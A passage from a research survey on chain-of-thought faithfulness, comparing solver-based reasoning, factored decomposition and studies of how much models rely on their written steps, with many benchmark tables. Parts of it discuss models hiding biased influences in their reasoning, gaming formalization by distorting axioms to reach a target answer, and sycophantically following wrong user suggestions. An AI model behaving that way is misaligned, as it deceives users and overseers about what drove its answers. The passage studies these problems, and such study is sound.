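On both math sets, a plan added only about three points, and nearly all the benefit of chain of thought came from execution. Lyu and colleagues had seen something similar with Codex. When they had it state the result of its own program instead of having the program run, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 72.3% to 21.5%, barely above its score with no reasoning.

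A solver executes a plan better than a model does, but this improves accuracy only when execution is difficult. On GSM8K-Hard, which has the same problems as GSM8K but with larger numbers, the solver scored 20 points higher than chain of thought. On GSM8K itself, where Llama could already do the arithmetic, the solver scored 1.7 points lower.

On FOLIO, the solver scored 2.4 to 7.8 points below chain of thought for all four models in the detailed results. FOLIO's sentences are more natural than those of the artificial puzzles, and between 17% and 47% of the translations didn't run. Sprague and colleagues used a random guess as the answer when a translation failed. GPT-4o Mini had the largest loss, and a quarter of its translations failed. If a third of the guesses were right, the solver must have answered about 72% of the remaining problems correctly, slightly more than the 70.4% that chain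 of thought scored on the full set. The problems whose translations ran may have been easier, but failed translations seem to account for most of the loss.

Logic-LM gained on FOLIO because it handled these failures differently. GPT-4's working translations gave correct answers to about 64% of all the questions. Guessing on the fifth of questions where translation failed would have raised the total to about 71%, the same as chain of thought. Logic-LM instead used chain of thought on those questions, which added another eight points. On AR-LSAT, two-thirds of the answers came from this fallback. A system can avoid much of the accuracy loss from failed translations this way, but the fallback answers are not guaranteed to follow from the written reasoning.

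### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee of faithfulness is strong because the solver receives only the program or formulas. The question has no direct effect on the solver's result, just as it had none on Selection-Inference's inference call. Both 2023 papers base their case for faithfulness on this design, and their main experiments measure accuracy.

The guarantee doesn't cover how the model writes the program, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that this stage is opaque. In the car park example, a model that had already done the sum could write `total_cars = 5`. The interpreter would return 5, and the program would still faithfully describe how the solver got its answer. A reader could easily spot this because the code contains no addition.

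It would be harder to spot on a general-knowledge question. In another of Lyu and colleagues' examples, the question is whether a pear would sink in water. The model recalls the densities of pears and water, writes them in Datalog, and lets the solver compare them. If the prompt also said that a professor thinks pears sink, the model might write too high a density for the pear and never mention the professor. The solver would correctly conclude from this number that the pear sinks. Like Selection-Inference, a solver therefore prevents ignored reasoning but still allows biased reasoning.

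The English comments are a weaker point still, because the interpreter skips them. People who can't read code have to rely on them, yet removing them from the prompt hardly changed accuracy on GSM8K (72.8% without them, 72.3% with them). Lyu and colleagues tried forcing the comments and code to agree by requiring the code for each subquestion to use exactly the earlier results its comment listed, and by ruling out circular dependencies between subquestions. With 40 attempts per question, these rules lowered accuracy on all five math benchmarks, by between 0.1 and 5.9 points. On three of the five, Faithful CoT had beaten chain of thought with the same number of attempts, but scored below it once the rules were added. On GSM8K it fell from 80.0% to 75.0%, while chain of thought scored 78.0%. This is the most direct evidence in the paper that making reasoning faithful lowers accuracy, though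 the rules are crude and could reject a correct program because its comment left something out.

A program can also reach the right answer from false facts. Lyu and colleagues paid people to check the reasoning behind correct answers, and the checkers judged only 66.7% of it fully correct on StrategyQA. In one case, the model correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but its reasoning contained the claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

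*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) raises the same concern about newer models that write both the formulas and the proof. A proof checker verifies the proof but not the translation. In everyday logic problems, the model must also invent predicates and axioms, with no standard library to constrain them. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were tested on 303 logic problems. In some conditions they were told which answer to prove, which could lead a model to distort an axiom to reach that answer. A comparison system fixes the translation before the proof begins. This prevents a model from changing the premises when a proof fails, but not from guessing the answer before it translates.

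### Adaptive solvers and relaxed logic

Logic-LM needs someone to choose the solver in advance. In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2025), the model chooses it. The model breaks the input into separate problems, labels each with a type of reasoning, and translates each for the matching solver. GPT-4o chose the expected solver 98% of the time. On a mixture of five benchmarks, the system reached 92.1% accuracy, compared with 70.7% for chain of thought with the same labels in its prompt.

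FOLIO was again the exception. The system scored 69.1%, while GPT-4o with labels for the problem type scored 71.1% using chain of thought and 76.0% using plain prompting. Without the labels, GPT-4o scored about 64% with either method. Knowing the problem type therefore helped GPT-4o more on FOLIO than using a solver did.

Small models did far worse. Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.0% on the mixture with solvers and 42.0% with chain of thought, mainly because its formulas didn't run. Training it on GPT-4o's translations raised the solver score to 41.0%. GPT-4o's errors were mostly formulas that ran but had the wrong meaning, or solver outputs that it misread. Better models thus make fewer of the mistakes that a solver can detect, and the remaining mistakes can come with a valid proof.

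Part of the accuracy loss on FOLIO comes from restricting what the reasoning may draw on, rather than from syntax. In *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2025) had models reason in a symbolic notation that no external solver had to run. This beat ordinary chain of thought on three benchmarks but did worse on FOLIO. In a problem about the tennis player Djokovic, chain of thought filled a gap with the outside knowledge that he is a famous athlete, while the symbolic version used only the statements provided. Using such a fact doesn't make a chain of thought unfaithful if it states the fact openly, so a system could in principle relax the restriction.

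*Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives each translated statement $\varphi$ a weight $w(\varphi) = e^{-H(\varphi)}$, where $H(\varphi)$ is the model's average uncertainty per token when it wrote the statement. If the statements contradict each other, the solver keeps the consistent subset with the largest total weight. For example, a model might translate three statements as "Anne is older than Bob", "Bob is older than Carl" and "Carl is older than Anne", which can't all be true. If their weights are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the solver drops the last one and continues.

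If several answers remain possible, the solver looks for a single missing fact that would settle the question, and the model checks whether the text or common sense supports it. This brings in outside knowledge, but it could also let the model decide the answer, because a model that had already guessed could accept or reject the fact to fit its guess. The system still uses chain of thought when a translation is badly damaged.

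Wang and colleagues' newest model was OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

| Benchmark | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | Soft logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 98.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| ProofWriter | 87.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| FOLIO | 74.5% | 76.4% | 78.1% |
| LogicalDeduction | 76.6% | 88.7% | 90.0% |

Logic-LM trailed chain of thought on PrOntoQA by 15.6 points with GPT-4 in 2023, but that loss has since disappeared. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it trailed by 6.0 points with GPT-4o and 4.0 with DeepSeek-R1, and led by 1.5 with GPT-5.4. The likely reason is that newer models translate the problems into logic more accurately, since the solvers never caused the errors.

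The chain-of-thought scores may be too low, however, because Wang and colleagues limited every response to 1,000 tokens, which could cut short the reasoning of models that normally write much more. Baselines also vary between papers. Wang and colleagues measured 74.0% for GPT-4o with chain of thought on ProofWriter, where Xu and colleagues had measured 52.5% even with the labels. With 200 problems per benchmark, the soft-logic method's 3.6-point lead on FOLIO could be due to chance.

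With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, its guarantee also covered fewer than half the answers on FOLIO. The solver handled 93 problems and got 80% right, while 106 went to chain of thought, which got 59% right. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested StrategyQA, where Faithful CoT fell furthest behind chain of thought, so the improvement since 2023 is clearest on problems that were already close to formal logic.

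## July 2023: Answering subquestions separately, and the first measured trade-off

Selection-Inference and the solver systems restricted what could influence the answer, but their designers never tested how much the answer depended on the written steps. In July 2023, researchers at Anthropic measured both accuracy and faithfulness for three ways of writing out reasoning. The method that did best on every faithfulness measure was the least accurate of the three, 4.2 percentage points below an ordinary chain of thought, but it was the most accurate when the prompt suggested a wrong answer.

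### Two ways to decompose a question

In one example from Radhakrishnan and colleagues, the model must say whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. In **factored decomposition**, the model first writes a subquestion for each band, asking when it formed. It then answers each subquestion in a fresh context that contains neither the original question nor the other subquestion. It answers 1996 for The Shins and 2004 for Paramore. In the last stage, recomposition, the model reads the original question, both subquestions and their answers, and picks "yes".

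Some subquestions depend on earlier answers. Another example asks for the maiden name of the wife of the NBA's all-time leading scorer. The model writes three subquestions and leaves gaps in the second and third. Once a separate call has returned LeBron James, the model rewrites the second as "Who is the wife of LeBron James?" and sends it to another fresh context. It continues until it signals that it can answer the original question, $q$. In outline,

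$$\{q_i\} = \text{Decompose}(q), \qquad a_i = \text{Answer}(q_i), \qquad \text{answer} = \text{Recompose}\big(q, (q_1, a_1), \ldots, (q_n, a_n)\big).$$

**Chain-of-thought decomposition** uses the same format of subquestions and subanswers, but the model writes them all in a single call, with the original question in view. In the two-bands example, the text is nearly the same as in factored decomposition. Comparing this method with an ordinary chain of thought shows the effect of the question-and-answer format, and comparing it with factored decomposition mainly shows the effect of separate contexts.

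Factored decomposition offers a weaker guarantee than Selection-Inference, where the call that produces the answer never receives the question. In factored decomposition, the recomposition call receives $q$, so the model could still answer it directly without relying on the subanswers. A subquestion can also repeat the original question. One worked example in the prompt asks whether Michael Jackson was born in the United States, and its only subquestion repeats that question word for word. The chain-of-thought version of the example at least includes the fact that he was born in Gary, Indiana. The model may also write out reasoning when it answers a subquestion, but only the result is passed on, so a reader of the final trace doesn't see how the model reached each subanswer.

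### What separate answers cost

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used one model, which was built on the same base model as Claude 1.3 and trained with human feedback. They drew five samples at a time and kept the one scored highest by a second model trained to predict human preferences. The test set had 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four tasks. The prompts for all the methods below included 14 worked examples.

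| Task | Few-shot, no reasoning | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (yes-or-no questions that combine several facts) | 77.0% | 87.3% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no general knowledge) | 79.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 83.0% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 88.0% | 91.0% | 90.3% | 85.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 74.7% | 78.7% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
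| Average | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |

Chain of thought adds 6.3 points to the few-shot baseline's accuracy, and factored decomposition adds 2.1, a third as much. Factored decomposition is therefore 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought, with wrong answers rising from 14.0% to 18.2%, or about 50 more mistakes in 1,200 questions. Chain-of-thought decomposition is only 0.4 points below chain of thought, so nearly all of the loss appears when the model answers subquestions in separate contexts.

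To judge whether these gaps could be chance, take two methods with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ questions each. The standard error of the difference between them is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

For chain of thought and factored decomposition, with $n = 1{,}200$, the formula gives a standard error of 1.5 points. The 4.2-point gap is 2.8 times that, and a gap at least that large would appear in about one in 200 experiments if the two methods were equally accurate. The 0.4-point gap between chain of thought and chain-of-thought decomposition is well within its standard error of 1.4 points. The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent. If both methods tend to fail on the same questions, the true standard error is smaller and the evidence for the 4.2-point loss in accuracy is stronger.

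The 2.1-point gain over the few-shot baseline, which uses no written reasoning, is less certain, at 1.3 standard errors, and it varies by task. Factored decomposition gained 6.0 points on HotpotQA, 4.0 on StrategyQA and only 0.6 on TruthfulQA, and it lost 2.3 on OpenBookQA. Compared with chain of thought, it lost between 3.4 and 5.3 points on every task. The standard error for a single task is roughly 3 points, so the consistency of that loss across tasks is stronger evidence than the result on any one task.

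The prompts probably favoured factored decomposition. The researchers chose the 14 examples for its prompt first, and they added and revised examples when they noticed failures, such as subquestions that made no sense on their own. They then used the same example questions in the prompts for the other methods. With a less carefully developed prompt, factored decomposition might have lost more accuracy.

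### How much the answers depended on the reasoning

The faithfulness results combine truncation, corruption and biased prompts:

| Test | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation score (0 to 100) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a corrupted step | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change with a biased prompt, in points | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

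A truncation score of 10.8 means that when the reasoning was cut short, the model gave the same answer as with the full reasoning about 89% of the time, averaged over all possible stopping points. With factored decomposition, it did so about 80% of the time. Its answer therefore depended more on the subanswers, though it still often gave the same answer without all of them.

On the corruption test, most of the gain in reliance on the stated reasoning came with almost no loss of accuracy. Writing the reasoning as questions and answers raised the share of changed answers by 19.1 points, and the loss of accuracy was too small to distinguish from zero. Answering the subquestions in separate contexts added another 4.9 points but lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. On the truncation test, the question-and-answer format contributed only 0.9 points of the 9.7-point improvement, and separate contexts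 contributed the rest.

Part of the difference may come from how easily the model can recover from a mistake. In one chain of thought about what happens to people who see a full moon, the corrupted step stated that they turn into wolves. The model kept writing, concluded that nothing special happens, and gave its original, correct answer. In a factored decomposition about whether spiders can help farmers who grow aubergines, the corrupted subanswer stated that spiders don't eat pests. The model changed its answer from "yes" to "no".

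The recomposition prompt also encourages the model to rely on the subanswers, stating that they have been selected for their accuracy and that "you should defer to them on all matters". The prompt for chain-of-thought decomposition has no such instruction, so the instruction can't explain the jump from 9.6% to 28.7%. It may explain some of factored decomposition's further lead on both truncation and corruption. Reliance caused by an instruction still counts as reliance, but the experiment can't separate the instruction's effect from that of the fresh contexts. Deferring to a wrong subanswer also produces a wrong answer, so the instruction could have raised the faithfulness scores and lowered the accuracy.

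All three corruption figures are probably too low. Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that just over two-thirds of the corrupted samples contained a mistake that should almost certainly change the answer. If that share was the same for each method and only those answers changed, these serious mistakes would have changed the answer about 14% of the time with chain of thought and still only about 50% of the time with factored decomposition.

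### A wrong suggestion reverses the ranking

In one biased-prompt test, the user says that they think a particular answer is correct but would like to hear the model's view. The suggested answer is always wrong. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Task | Few-shot, no reasoning | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
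| HotpotQA | 52.7% | 68.3% | 53.3% | 77.7% |
| StrategyQA | 53.0% | 50.3% | 47.3% | 71.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 81.7% | 76.3% | 74.3% | 77.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 63.7% | 51.0% | 63.7% |
| Average | 63.1% | 64.7% | 56.5% | 72.6% |

(The original chart prints 57.3% for chain-of-thought decomposition on StrategyQA. Only 47.3% fits the drop of 40.7 points printed beside it and the overall average.)

Chain of thought lost 21.3 points of accuracy and factored decomposition lost 9.2. Factored decomposition therefore went from 4.2 points behind chain of thought to 7.9 points ahead, a lead of more than four standard errors. The calls that answer subquestions receive the user's suggestion only if a subquestion repeats it. The decomposition and recomposition calls do receive it, which is presumably why factored decomposition still lost accuracy.

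The reversal comes almost entirely from the two yes-or-no tasks, where there is only one wrong answer to suggest. Factored decomposition led chain of thought by 21.0 points on StrategyQA and 9.4 on HotpotQA, but by only 1.4 on OpenBookQA, and the two methods tied on TruthfulQA. On OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, the few-shot prompt with no reasoning scored highest. Prompting without reasoning can therefore also help a model resist a suggestion, and on some tasks it may work better than separate contexts.

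These averages also show how common misleading prompts would have to be for factored decomposition to pay for itself in accuracy alone. If a share $s$ of prompts contains a wrong suggestion and the rest contain none, the two methods break even when

$$86.0 - 21.3s = 81.8 - 9.2s, \qquad s = \frac{4.2}{12.1} \approx 0.35.$$

So about a third of all prompts would need to contain a wrong suggestion. The true threshold is probably higher, because users also suggest right answers, which would help a method that follows suggestions more closely.

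Chain-of-thought prompting lost 21.3 points of accuracy and few-shot prompting lost 16.6, so writing out reasoning seems to have made this model easier to mislead. That may not hold for later models. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) compares answers with and without a chain of thought under biased prompts, and concludes that reasoning reduces sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, but can also mask it. If newer models' chains of thought resist suggestions better, factored decomposition would have a smaller advantage in this test.

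The methods differed little in a second biased-prompt test. The researchers rearranged the worked examples so that the correct option was always "A", and tested questions with a different correct option. Chain of thought lost 1.2 points, chain-of-thought decomposition lost 2.8, and factored decomposition gained 2.1, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues attributed to noise. The biased-prompt figures in the earlier table are averages of this test and the suggested-answer test.

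### Combining the tests into one score

Radhakrishnan and colleagues drew a Pareto chart using the average of the three rescaled measures. On this chart, factored decomposition is the most faithful method, followed by chain-of-thought decomposition and then chain of thought. Chain-of-thought decomposition's place in the middle depends on how the three measures are weighted.

A common way to rescale is to give the lowest method 0 and the highest 1 on each test. Applied to these results, it gives:

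| Test | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.00 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Corruption | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Biased prompts | 0.38 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Chain-of-thought decomposition scores more than twice as high as chain of thought, even though it did worst of the three methods under biased prompts. Truncation and corruption both test for ignored reasoning, so averaging the tests equally gives that problem twice the weight of biased reasoning. If the two problems counted equally, chain of thought would score 0.19 and chain-of-thought decomposition 0.22. Chain of thought would score higher if biased prompts counted for more than about 54% of the total.

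This matters because chain-of-thought decomposition appears on the chart to improve faithfulness with almost no loss of accuracy. It does make the model less likely to ignore its reasoning, but it leaves that reasoning more open to hidden influences than a chain of thought does. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the tests give conflicting results and don't claim that any of them matters more than another.

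Factored decomposition did best on all three measures, so it ranks first under any weighting. But its score of 1.00 means only that it beat two other methods, not that its reasoning was fully faithful, since two-thirds of its answers stayed the same when a step was corrupted.

### Subquestions without enough context

In factored decomposition, the model sometimes wrote a subquestion that left out something the next call needed. The prompt includes an instruction to avoid this, for example by never writing "the teacher" without explaining who the teacher is. A call without enough context can answer "Unknown". The model was then supposed to reword the subquestion, but it sometimes asked the same thing and again got no answer.

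Even complete subanswers didn't always settle the question. Sometimes they supported several options, and the model chose one without explaining why. One TruthfulQA question asks when to watch out for vampires, and the correct option is that you shouldn't, because vampires aren't real. The model asked whether vampires exist "according to common folklore and mythology" and got the answer "no", which was all it needed. But it went on to ask when they are active and whether the moon affects them, and a further call returned the answer that the time to watch out is during a new moon. No option mentioned a new moon, so the model picked "in dark places".

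Missing context can also make a method look more faithful than it is. In another test, users described their own views before asking about philosophy, politics or language research. A model uninfluenced by these views should disagree with the user about half the time. The tested model disagreed 14.7% of the time when using factored decomposition and 4.7% when using chain of thought. Radhakrishnan and colleagues rightly don't count the higher rate as a gain in faithfulness. The model often reasoned openly about what the user believed, so the influence wasn't hidden, and it probably disagreed more under factored decomposition because the subquestions left out the user's views.

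The loss of accuracy and the resistance to suggestions may therefore have the same cause. When the model answers a subquestion in a fresh context, it has only the part of the original question that the subquestion includes. This helps if the omitted part is a misleading suggestion, but hurts if the answer depends on it.

### Could training remove the cost?

The 2023 model had not been specially trained to decompose questions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues were unsure whether the trade-off would persist after such training, and hoped the training might produce a method that was both more accurate and more faithful. They had tested only one model on four tasks. No later study appears to have repeated their full comparison on a newer model. Nor does any appear to have trained a model for factored decomposition and then run the same faithfulness tests, though later work does provide evidence about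 accuracy.

The closest check is by Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*. They tested nine models on 1,433 questions from six datasets, using decompositions that they had verified by hand. The model either answered directly, answered all the subquestions in one call, or answered each in an isolated call without the original question. These are unweighted averages over the six datasets for the five largest models:

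| Model | Direct answer | Change with one call, in points | Change with isolated calls, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.1% | +11.0 | +12.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2% | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9% | −3.0 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | +0.3 | −3.7 |

Isolated calls scored 3.9 points below a single call with GPT-5.1 and 3.7 points below with Gemini 2.5 Pro, similar to the equivalent gap of 3.8 points in 2023. The other three models showed almost no gap. Badly written subquestions can't explain the drops, because Madhwal and colleagues had checked every decomposition. A likely cause is that an early mistake enters the next subquestion, and later calls don't include the original question, so the mistake can't be caught by checking against it.

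The direct baseline also differs between models. GPT-5.1 ran at medium reasoning effort, so it could reason before giving a "direct" answer. Some of the open models' large gains may just be the usual benefit of writing out steps.

Madhwal and colleagues suggest also using decomposition to check the direct answer, replacing it with "I don't know" when the decomposed answer disagrees. Disagreement between the two answers detected errors better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty. The check doesn't make the direct answers more faithful, but it preserves the accuracy of those that remain.

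Training can remove the accuracy deficit of at least one form of decomposition. *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to split competition math problems into subproblems and solve them. Before training, the small open model Qwen3-4B scored 42.7% with chain of thought and 40.2% with decomposition. After training, decomposition reached 46.1%, while a model trained to use chain of thought fell to 37.5%. The reported gain of 8.6 points is partly due to this drop in the baseline, and the gain over the original chain of thought is 3.4 points. In a longer training run on harder problems, the two methods scored 51.3% and 49.9%.

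This is closer to chain-of-thought decomposition than to factored decomposition, because the model solves all the subproblems in one context that includes the original problem. The reward for solving depends only on the final answer. Liang and colleagues argue that this also rewards correct subanswers, but they assume in their proof that the subanswers determine the final answer, which a faithfulness test would need to establish. They also had to require at least three subproblems, because otherwise the model stopped writing useful ones during training and went back to solving the problem directly.

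Isolated contexts have been more accurate and more reliable in a small, controlled setting. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) trained a tiny model from scratch to decide whether a player can force a win in 4×4 Go. The model opens a separate context for each later position it needs to evaluate, and that context returns only "win" or "lose". An exact solver supplied the training examples. For comparison, an equally small model learned from the same examples with an ordinary chain of thought.

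| Measure | Chain of thought | Isolated contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 96.9% | 99.2% |
| Correct answer with a valid proof | 81.6% | 96.9% |

The chain-of-thought model gave the right answer without a valid proof in 15.3% of cases, compared with 2.3% for the model with isolated contexts. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can use a shortcut to reach the right answer here, since there are only two options and the board is small. A valid proof makes a shortcut less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model could guess the result and still write a correct proof. Go also divides exactly into smaller positions that can each be evaluated alone, so the model never has to decide what context to pass on, whereas general-knowledge questions rarely divide this neatly.

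Other recent work trains the decomposition step. *DecompRL* (2026) trains one copy of a model to split programming problems into parts and another to write the code for each part. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a decomposer to write subquestions that guide the training of a second model. Both methods reward decompositions that lead to correct results. A decomposition can earn that reward even if the final answer doesn't depend on the subanswers in the way a reader would assume.

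## 2023 to 2026: Whether larger models rely less on their stated reasoning

Evidence since 2023 suggests that models rely less on written steps for questions they can already answer without them, and that size matters mainly because larger models can answer more such questions. This bears on separate calls, solvers and factored decomposition, which all try to make a model's answer depend on its written steps. If reliance falls as models grow, forcing a model to use its steps could become harder with each generation, and perhaps reduce accuracy more. Whether a model reports what influenced its answer seems to have little to do with its size.

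### Eight tasks and one family of models

Lanham and colleagues first tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In the table, higher truncation and corruption scores mean that the model relied more on its stated reasoning.

| Task | Truncation score | Corruption score | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
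| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% | +15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% | +1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% | +4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% | +2.7 |
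| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% | +2.3 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% | +0.8 |

Writing out reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets. The model can rely on reasoning that doesn't help it. On LogiQA, reasoning added only one point of accuracy, yet the truncation score was the second highest of the eight tasks. On HellaSwag, reasoning lowered its accuracy.

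High accuracy puts a limit on these scores. On ARC Easy, the model is wrong on 4% of questions without reasoning and on 4% with it. Its two answers can differ only where at least one of them is wrong, so at most 8% of answers can change. In general, if accuracy is $a_0$ without reasoning and $a_1$ with it, the share of questions $S$ that get the same answer both times must satisfy

$$a_0 + a_1 - 1 \;\le\; S \;\le\; 1 - |a_1 - a_0|.$$

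This allows anything from 0% to 85% for AQuA but only 92% to 100% for ARC Easy, so a low reliance score on ARC Easy is inevitable regardless of how the model produced its text.

Lanham and colleagues then compared models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. To save computation, they measured only $S$, which involves removing all of the reasoning. They expected larger models to rely less on their reasoning, because a model that can already predict the answer confidently needs it less. As expected, on seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter (13B) model changed its answer without the reasoning more often than the 175B model did.

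On six tasks, the 13B model changed its answer more often than both the smaller and the larger models, so a graph of $S$ against size is V-shaped. Lanham and colleagues suspect that the smaller models couldn't yet use a chain of thought, since it improved their accuracy little or not at all.

They also tested addition, where they could control the difficulty. An easy problem was 264 + 964, and a harder one was 95 + 86 + 98 + 42 + 16 + 63 + 58 + 34, which the 175B model solved by adding the numbers in pairs. The largest problems had 16 numbers. For each kind of problem, larger models more often gave the same answer with and without reasoning, and models of every size did so more often on easier problems. The models wrote out their answers instead of choosing from a list, so two different mistakes would rarely produce the same number. The same-answer rate is probably close to the share of sums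 a model can do without written steps.

Lanham and colleagues conclude that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model than the best one available, especially for easy tasks. They would then lose accuracy because of the model they chose, rather than the method used to make its reasoning faithful.

### How much of the pattern is accuracy

Lanham and colleagues tested a single family of unreleased models. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the size comparison on three public families: Llama 2 (7 billion to 70 billion parameters), FLAN-T5 with the related FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion), and Pythia DPO (70 million to 2.8 billion).

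They suspected that some small models simply preferred a particular letter. A model that always answers "B" gives the same answer with and without reasoning, but it hasn't worked anything out in advance. To correct for this, they shuffled the options, asked each question again without reasoning, and measured how often the model picked the same letter as before. Call this rate $N$. Their normalised score is

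$$\text{normalised unfaithfulness} = \frac{S}{N}.$$

Three invented models answering four-option questions show how the score behaves:

| Invented model | $S$ | $N$ | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks "B" | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Always right, with or without reasoning | 100% | 25% | 4 |
| Always right with reasoning, guesses at random without it | 25% | 25% | 1 |

The raw rate $S$ is the same for a model that picks "B" whatever it has written and a model that knows every answer. The normalised score separates them, but it gives the model that always picks "B" the same score as one that depends entirely on its reasoning. That seems wrong as a measure of reliance, because the model that always picks "B" is ignoring its reasoning.

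The correction made a large difference to the smallest models. The table shows ARC Easy results from a simpler version of the same check, in which Bentham and colleagues changed the order of the options between the answer with reasoning and the answer without it.

| Model | Accuracy with reasoning | Same answer, options in the same order | Same answer, options in different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
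| Pythia DPO 70M | 25.6% | 99.4% | 25.0% |
| Pythia DPO 1B | 23.4% | 33.6% | 23.0% |
| Pythia DPO 2.8B | 26.4% | 31.4% | 24.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 72.4% | 75.5% | 67.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 83.9% | 83.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 90.9% | 91.1% | 89.2% |

The smallest Pythia model looks even more post-hoc than the largest Llama when the options stay in the same order, but its rate falls to the level of random guessing when the order changes. The left side of the V in the Pythia results therefore came mostly from a preference for certain answer letters. Bentham and colleagues had no access to the models that Lanham and colleagues tested, so they couldn't check whether the same preference explains the V in those results.

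Bentham and colleagues also compared both scores with accuracy across all their models and tasks. In a linear fit, accuracy accounted for 2.5% of the variation in the raw same-answer rate ($R^2 = 0.025$) and 74% of the variation in the normalised score ($R^2 = 0.740$). They object that a measure so strongly correlated with accuracy would count any model as unfaithful on any task it does well. They advise against using the rate of changed answers to measure faithfulness.

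Some of that correlation comes from the formula. When the options move, a model that can identify the right answer switches to that answer's new letter, so $N$ falls as accuracy rises, and dividing by a smaller $N$ gives a higher score. Division can't be the whole explanation, because the check with different option orders doesn't use it and had an even higher $R^2$, 0.862. But even without division, the inequality above ties the same-answer rate to accuracy when accuracy is high, so some correlation was bound to appear once the letter habit no longer hid it.

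The turning point at 13B didn't hold across model families, which undermines the idea that there is an ideal model size for faithful reasoning. In Llama 2, reliance on stated reasoning was already falling from 7B, the smallest size available. In Pythia DPO, the turning point was at 1B, among models that were mostly guessing. On addition, Llama 2's reliance peaked at 13B for both two-digit and three-digit numbers, but with only three sizes to compare, a small shift in the peak as problems got harder wouldn't have been visible.

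The drop in reliance among capable models remained after normalisation. Llama 2 showed it under both the raw and the normalised score. In the runs with shuffled options, the 70B model gave the same answer with and without reasoning more often than the 7B model on six of the eight tasks. The exceptions were AQuA and MMLU, where reasoning raised the 70B model's accuracy by 10.2 and 11.6 points but didn't help the 7B model. The samples were small, so on these two tasks the 70B model may have relied on its reasoning about as much as the 7B model, not more. Either way, reliance didn't fall on the tasks where reasoning helped the larger model but not the smaller one.

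In the Llama results on ARC Easy, moving from the 70B model to the 7B model raises the share of answers that change with reasoning from 8.9% to 24.5%, but lowers accuracy from 90.9% to 72.4%. The extra changes don't clearly show greater faithfulness. Reasoning made the 7B model 3.6 points less accurate, and some of its answers probably changed because its text was sampled at random.

### Following someone else's reasoning

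The same-answer rate shows whether a model needs its reasoning. Paul and colleagues also measured whether a model uses the reasoning it is given. Their indirect effect is the number of accuracy points a model loses when it receives reasoning written for an altered question, and their direct effect is the loss when only the question changes.

| Task | Model | Accuracy with its own reasoning | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
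|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no general knowledge) | ChatGPT | 69.2% | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| | GPT-4 | 93.5% | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | ChatGPT | 70.1% | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| | GPT-4 | 81.1% | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | ChatGPT | 58.8% | 21.1 | 27.4 |
| | GPT-4 | 72.5% | 29.1 | 48.0 |

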